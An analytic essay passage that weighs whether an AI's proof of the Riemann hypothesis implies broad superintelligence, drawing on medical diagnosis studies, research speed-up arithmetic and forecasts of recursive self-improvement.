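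In the same interview, Litt predicted that AI would not solve any of the Millennium problems on its own within ten years. By September 2026, OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, in 88 hours according to Mukunda. So the models' weakness in a field today is poor evidence that they will still be weak there in a year, whether any improvement comes from transfer or new training.

### Medical diagnosis

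Microsoft has compared an AI system, MAI-DxO, with doctors on a set of settled medical cases. *Science* published the latest results on 22 October 2026. Earlier medical models typically examined all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO starts with little information and chooses what to ask and which tests to order.

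Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the design in an earlier version of the study. They took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and gave each doctor or AI system two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or system could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper had the full case file and revealed a finding only in reply to a specific request. Another, the Judge, scored the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counted as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with a perfect answer.

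MAI-DxO makes a single language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one ranks the most likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases in the 2026 study. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Because only the physicians did much better on the typical cases, the system's lead on the difficult ones probably comes partly from knowing about more rare diseases than any general physician does.

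In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) had objected to the earlier version, in which 21 generalist physicians worked without textbooks or colleagues. The new figures address part of this objection. References raised the physicians' score by 14 points, less than a quarter of the 61-point gap between MAI-DxO and physicians without references. But the comparison still left out the teams of specialists who would often handle such cases in a hospital.

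The cases were published between 2017 and 2025, so a recent model's training data may include some of them. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases partly to guard against this, but the training data of a later model could include those too.

The earlier version also contains some of the best evidence for transfer. It tested OpenAI's general models GPT-4o and o3 without Microsoft's panel of doctors, and these two models differ greatly in mathematics:

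| Model | AIME mathematics contest | Difficult diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 96.7% | 78.6% | $7,850 |

o3 was better than GPT-4o at both mathematics and diagnosis, as we would expect if Wang's argument is right. This doesn't show that skill at mathematics caused the better diagnoses, because o3 was newer and differed from GPT-4o in other ways. It also spent nearly three times as much on tests and visits, so its higher score may be partly due to having more information.

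Microsoft's panel is an example of what Wang calls plumbing. With the panel, o3 scored 79.9% at $2,397 per case, less than a third of its cost without it. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. This supports, at least inside a simulation, Wang's view that engineers can do much of the remaining work once a model is intelligent enough.

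### Forecasting

Predicting world events should be harder for AI than mathematics, because the feedback is slow and noisy. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good.

It therefore takes many questions to tell whether an AI or a person is the better forecaster. On Metaculus's usual logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead means that the leader typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher, such as 61% instead of 50%. A 1-point lead corresponds to 50.5% instead of 50%.

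Developers have an archive of past questions with known answers, so a model can practise forecasting without waiting for events. But they have to keep the model from learning the outcomes in other ways, such as from later news reports.

Wang expected AI to outperform the top human experts in almost every field, but AI may never beat them by much at forecasting, because some events are close to random. If the best possible estimate of an event's probability is 60%, a superintelligence could not give a better one.

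### Small errors and visual perception

Many jobs outside mathematics require a model to be right consistently, and a single proof can't show that it would be. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get five questions in a row right only about 86% of the time.

Such errors matter most in work where nothing catches them. If each step of a 20-step job has a 97% chance of success, the chance of getting them all right is only 54%. Claude had Lean to reject wrong steps in the proof, while a nurse who gives the wrong drug may find out only when the patient reacts.

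The proof is also no evidence of visual perception, which surgeons, biologists and engineers all need. If a model misreads a simple picture, the cause is not obviously one of the remaining obstacles Wang lists, which are know-how, plumbing and experimentation. Wang could reply that perception isn't part of intelligence, but then his list should include it as another obstacle.

The diagnosis study is not much of a test of perception either. The Gatekeeper reported its findings in plain language, so MAI-DxO could score highly without interpreting scans itself, even if its visual perception was poor.

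### What the proof would show about a person

If a person had proved the Riemann hypothesis alone, they would have planned a long project, judged which approaches deserved their time and remembered what they had learned from the failures. People use these abilities in other work too, so it would be reasonable to expect such a person to do well at a difficult job outside mathematics.

The inference is weaker for Claude, because a model can sometimes use other resources in place of an ability. It can make hundreds of attempts instead of choosing carefully, as a person would have to, and it can keep written notes instead of relying on memory. Alpöge also did some of the planning by steering the work towards the right setting.

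But these substitutes can't explain everything. If each step of a 100-step argument offered 10 choices, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible routes, far too many for any computer to try. Claude must therefore have had a good sense of which steps were promising, which deserves to be called mathematical judgement. It is still uncertain whether the same judgement works in fields where Claude has had less practice.

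The inference about memory is even weaker. Litt complained in an interview with Epoch AI that models could read about a new mathematical object but couldn't "make friends with it", as mathematicians do by playing with examples for months. He thought a model would need new training to learn a subject this way. Alpöge and Claude worked with new constructions for six weeks, so a model can evidently handle them within one project, at least with an expert's help. A person who had done the same work would also bring that experience to every later project.

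In the early 1900s, people made a similar mistake about a horse called Clever Hans, which seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell discusses the case in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* as a cautionary tale for judging machine cognition. A psychologist found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse was responding to small movements that people made without noticing. Claude can't have picked up the proof from such cues, because nobody had a proof. But Hans's audience also assumed that a right answer required the same abilities as it would in a person, and only testing the horse under different conditions exposed the error.

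ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research projects from eleven sciences, varies the conditions in this way by giving models different amounts of help. The newsletter Turing Post reports that scores fell sharply when models had no written procedure to follow. Removing further help, such as the name of the method, made little difference. The models were much better at carrying out a plan than devising one. This counts against premise 4 if devising a plan is part of intelligence, and Wang can call the weakness at planning missing know-how only by using that term very broadly. The result also fits Alpöge's account of the proof, in which he chose the direction and Claude did most of the technical work.

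### How much of the work is plumbing

According to Sola, Wang thinks the remaining obstacles are context, tools, data, access to experiments and the ability to act in the real world. The last of these covers a large part of what people do at work.

Diagnosis is only one part of medicine, and MAI-DxO was tested on it under convenient conditions. The Gatekeeper returned test results immediately and generated plausible ones for tests that were missing from the file. Real patients forget symptoms and miss appointments, and a biopsy result can take days. As EconoTimes notes, the simulation did not establish treatment quality or patient outcomes. The title of Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which announced the study, therefore suggests more than the results support.

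In biology, experiments often take longer than the thinking. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with 3 years of design and 9 years of trials. If AI made the design 1,000 times faster, the total would fall only to about 9 years. Better judgement about which drugs to test could help more. If AI raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in ten to two in ten, companies would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials. Greater intelligence helps in both cases, but each drug would still need 9 years of trials.

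Engineering is a mixed case. Engineers can test a circuit or a bridge quickly and cheaply in a simulation, so design is well suited to reinforcement learning. However, a model may find a design that works only because of a mistake in the simulation. Somebody also has to build the design, and the Manhattan Project spent 84% of its money on its two main production sites.

Plumbing and experimentation therefore take most of the time and money in these fields, even if they demand less intellect than proving a theorem. Wang may be right that people can supply them, but his wording makes them sound minor. The economics blog Noahpinion goes further than Wang and calls superintelligence "certainly here", yet says the world "remains much the same". One of its examples is long-distance trucking, which employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago. A single occupation is weak evidence, but more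 jobs should have changed by now if a lack of intelligence had been the main obstacle.

Mukunda adds that learning more becomes harder as knowledge grows. If so, AI may make the easier discoveries in a field quickly and then depend increasingly on long or expensive experiments.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO outside the simulation, with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. Keeping most of its lead would suggest that the practical problems left out of the simulation are a small obstacle in diagnosis, while losing most of it would mean the simulation had probably removed much of what makes diagnosis difficult.

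## Whether AI research is the easier problem

AI research has fewer practical obstacles than medicine. Its experiments run on computers and don't require waiting for patients to recover, and a model that writes code can start many of them itself. AI research also matters more to Wang's argument than any other field, because models that could automate all of it could help supply whatever AI still lacks in other fields.

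Wang expected this because he considered AI research "much less intellectually demanding" than the Riemann hypothesis, but he was comparing a whole occupation with a single problem. Most work in a mathematics department is also easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis, yet AI has not automated mathematics departments. Wang's conclusion requires models that can do every part of an AI researcher's job. For self-improvement to be fast as well, a lack of intelligence must be the main thing slowing that job down.

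### The parts of the job

| Part of AI research | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Having ideas | Intelligence |
| Writing code | Intelligence |
| Running experiments | Machines and time |
| Reading results | Intelligence, and the number of results |
| Choosing directions | Judgement, which comes partly from past experiments |
| Obtaining compute (computing power) | Money, chips and electricity |

Wang's comparison is most convincing for ideas. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that the past decade and a half of AI progress has not required much new theory. His main example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has explained to him how someone could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers already knew about attention, the transformer's central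 component, which helps a network carry information across long sequences.

If Douglas is right, researchers mainly lacked the persistence to combine ideas they already had, and AI has shown a lot of that persistence in mathematics. But Douglas already knows which combination worked. Researchers in 2015 had many others to try, and they could only find the best one by training networks.

A new idea in AI research is usually a guess until someone runs an experiment. Suppose 100 ideas look equally promising and 5 of them work. A very clever researcher might narrow the list to 20, but someone would still have to test them. Alpöge and Claude could check the steps of their proof with far less machinery.

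Interpreting the results takes intelligence too, but sometimes the data can't settle the question. If two training methods differ by less than the usual variation between runs, even a brilliant researcher needs more runs. Choosing research directions takes experience as well as intelligence, because a research director's judgement comes partly from having seen many projects fail.

Intelligence helps least with obtaining compute. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) argues that the two companies are on track to control most of the world's usable compute because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. A better model might help a company design better chips or earn the money to buy compute, but somebody would still have to manufacture the chips.

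An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests that compute is scarce even inside a leading company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that new security restrictions on the Astra model cut the compute allocated to Astra-class training experiments by 59.2% in a week. Compute allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss, so researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run.

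### How much faster research could go

Suppose thinking takes up a share p of the time a research project needs, and AI makes the thinking s times as fast. The rest of the time goes on waiting for experiments and stays the same. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. A 100-day project might involve 60 days of thinking (including coding and analysis) and 40 days of waiting. If thinking becomes ten times faster, it takes 6 days and the project takes 46, so research goes about 2.2 times faster. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still last 40 days, so research cannot go more than 2.5 times faster.

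| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |

The 60% is only an illustration, and the true share must vary between projects. A researcher may wait minutes for the computer when fixing a bug, but weeks when testing a new way of training large models. Researchers can also think about one experiment while another runs, which the formula doesn't account for.

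The formula implies that later rounds of recursive self-improvement can add much less speed than the first. In the 60% case, the first tenfold gain in thinking speed makes research 2.2 times faster, an increase of 117%. If this research produces models that think ten times faster again, the total speed-up rises only to about 2.5, a further increase of 13%.

Adding workers runs into the same limit. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an earlier statement of the self-improvement argument, imagines hundreds of millions of AGIs compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Under the formula, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if waiting takes up less than a tenth of the time, however many AGIs there are.

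But better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. A model might try an idea on a small network first, stop a hopeless run on its second day, or find a bug before it ruins a week of training. It could also write more efficient code, so that the same chips finish sooner. If these changes cut the 40 days of waiting to 10 and thinking still took 6, the project would take 16 days. Research would then be 6.25 times as fast, above the limit of 2.5 that applies when the waiting time is fixed.

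This is the best reply on Wang's behalf, though nobody knows how much the waiting can be reduced. Some effects appear only in large models, so results from small tests can be misleading. The company also has to train the finished model at full size. If that final run takes 15 of the 40 days and nobody can shorten it, the speed-up can't exceed a factor of about 6.7.

AI systems doing research would also need some of the chips for their own thinking. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. If the same chips could run experiments, a company has to divide them between the two uses.

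### OpenAI's figures

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

On 18 November, four days before Wang's essay, OpenAI published more figures in a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimated that when researchers gave its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without anyone stepping in in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

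Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

These results are hard to fit on a single scale of difficulty. In the month OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical results, its agents failed more than half of the tasks that a person could finish in an afternoon. A mathematician who could produce those results would rarely be so unreliable at these tasks, unless the work was unfamiliar.

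The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, which may have used cheaper models or less compute per task than OpenAI's mathematical work did. OpenAI's mathematical model also failed on most of the problems it tried. Still, the figures show that models can solve problems far beyond most researchers and yet need help with ordinary research tasks.

The tasks agents are worst at matter most if the aim is to automate everything. If a project needs one piece of monitoring and one piece of serving code, and success at one doesn't affect success at the other, agents would complete both unaided about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25). In its September report, OpenAI similarly expected the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

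The trend gives Wang's argument more support, because the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Better models may not explain all of this increase. The mix of tasks changed over the period, and researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate. People also intervened at least once in over half of the earlier successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks, during the six months covered by the September report.

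Agents chose few of the research directions. The September report found that high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text they produced, but this shows only what researchers asked for, not how well agents could plan if allowed to. In the November interviews, researchers criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

The same interviews suggest that agents have begun to contribute ideas. Researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. The researchers were speaking from memory and work for the company that sells the agents, so their accounts are weaker evidence than the success rates, but they concern generating ideas, the part of research that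 Wang's comparison is about.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, which implies that the agents are very valuable but can't yet do everyone's job.

### Whether progress as a whole is faster

A company can complete many more tasks without producing better models any sooner. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person, but the company also had much more compute than in 2025.

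The strongest evidence of an overall speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside the company and estimated that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI notes that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

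If AI assistance explained the whole increase and thinking made up 60% of the work, then by the formula a total speed-up of 1.9 would mean that thinking had become about 4.8 times faster. The upper end of the interval, 2.8, is above the limit of 2.5. A speed-up that large would require thinking to take up more than 60% of the work, or AI to reduce the waiting as well.

Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's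 above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI systems that help researchers design networks, adjust training settings, generate data and fix faults in later models. Agents already control part of the compute used to develop future versions of Gemini, according to *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (Radar Digital, 2026). Faisal adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim this process runs on its own.

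Both statements may be accurate. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so some of the work Kavukcuoglu had in mind came after the October report. AI might also help a company release several versions of a model quickly without improving the best version any faster. The settings also differ, since finding a large acceleration in a safety report might have obliged Google to take more precautions, while a newspaper interview is a chance to impress customers and investors. The October finding is more useful evidence because it concerns the overall rate of progress, but it may already be out of date.

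*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, says observers disagree about what AI's growing role in research means. Some see it as a sign that full automation is coming, and others as an ordinary extension of existing software. Programming tools have become faster many times without replacing programmers. Unlike those tools, AI agents can now complete open-ended tasks from a short instruction, and they succeed nearly half the time on the shorter tasks OpenAI measured.

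### Why Patel changed his forecast

Patel published his essay on 13 November, a week before the Riemann proof. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

A major reason was how quickly AI had improved at mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium problem. Unlike Wang's argument, Patel's doesn't depend on AI research being easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis. He argues that AI research suits the models better.

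In his view, mathematicians want more than proofs of a long list of conjectures. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method produces a better model, even if nobody can explain why. Trying thousands of small changes could therefore be far more useful in AI research than the equivalent would be in mathematics.

The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI has shown very little evidence of asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium problem without doing either. His reply is a good answer for AI research that improves known methods, but it is weaker if the next large advance depends on a new question, because a model working through a list of improvements might never come up with that question.

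Like Yudkowsky's argument, Patel's also depends on AI research having results that a computer can check. Cindy Wu, whom Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, objected that someone first has to define what to measure, and that most of the work is turning vague ideas of intelligence into measures a model can't game.

Patel's main answer is that researchers already have one such measure, the loss on held-out text. They hide some text from the model during training, then test how well it predicts each next word. If the model always gives the right word a probability of 25%, its loss is about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. If the probability rises to 50%, the loss falls to about 0.69. A computer can calculate the loss exactly, without human judgement.

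Loss is a good measure of progress in the first stage of training, when a model learns from text, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model will manage a six-month project or notice that a research question is badly posed. Patel has other measures of more general ability, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or how quickly an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These are closer to what Wu was asking for, but they are slower and harder to run, and developers could still train a model to do well on them without making it much better at other work.

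Wu also doubted that AI could automate the production of training data. To answer this, Patel and a Princeton student compared public collections of training text and network designs from 2019 to 2026. The computing cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps as much as $100,000. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly because of better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, which AI researchers can work on without being experts in medicine or law.

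This supports Patel's claim that AI could do much of the data work, but it doesn't show whether filtering and artificial text would be enough for models to master every field. A model that improves itself inside a data centre might still need new problems from the outside world, and it can't get those faster than the world produces them.

### What Erdil doubts

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects much slower change. He gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, hosted by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The title of an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast episode with Erdil, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, has an even longer timeline.

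| | Forecast or goal |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated in 2027, slightly more likely than not |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 (a goal) |
| Patel | AI equal to the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and to the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation in 2040 (median) |

Erdil says his main disagreement with the others is over a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, compute is fixed and real-world data is roughly fixed, but AI learns to use both so efficiently that progress speeds up enormously, for example by fitting 10 years of progress into six months. He gives this scenario a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

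Ten years of progress in six months is a 20-fold speed-up. The 100-day project in the example would have to finish in 5 days. Even if thinking took no time, AI would have to cut the waiting from 40 days to 5, an eightfold improvement in the use of experiments. Erdil can therefore accept that AI will do most of the thinking and still doubt that this scenario is likely. Patel has to believe either that waiting takes up little of the time or that AI can greatly reduce it.

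The forecasts are closer than their dates suggest. A median of 2040 leaves half the probability for earlier years, and Patel says in his introduction that Erdil gives around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI better than any human expert. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo both consider this close enough to 50% that society needs a serious plan either way.

The Riemann proof does little to settle the disagreement, because someone who expects slow automation could also have expected the proof. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a scenario in which, for several years in the late 2020s and early 2030s, AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics but worse than people at most office jobs, and world economic growth stays below 10% a year. The argument does not depend on AI speeding up its own development.

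Patel would count steady gains on his measures, including further solutions to open mathematical problems, as evidence that AI research is becoming automated. Given the scenario he doubts, Erdil should be more impressed if capability rose much faster while compute stayed the same. A better model trained on ten times as many chips would not show this, since the extra chips might explain the improvement.

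Success at video games could affect Patel's and Erdil's views differently. Patel treats quick mastery of a new game as a sign of general intelligence. Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median estimate for full automation is still 2040, so success at games would not by itself persuade him of Patel's view. An AI that learned each new game from very little practice would challenge his own view more seriously, because he thinks limited data is one of the constraints.

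A company could test the central question more directly by giving two similar research teams the same number of chips for three months and letting only one team use agents. The agents would have to run on that team's share of the chips, or the test would partly measure the benefit of having more chips. If the team with agents made twice as much progress, the result would resemble METR's estimate and fit Erdil's view. A twentyfold difference would support Kokotajlo's view.

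Such a test would need a good measure of progress, and good measures are becoming harder to find. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR published their work on 20 November, the day Alpöge released the proof.
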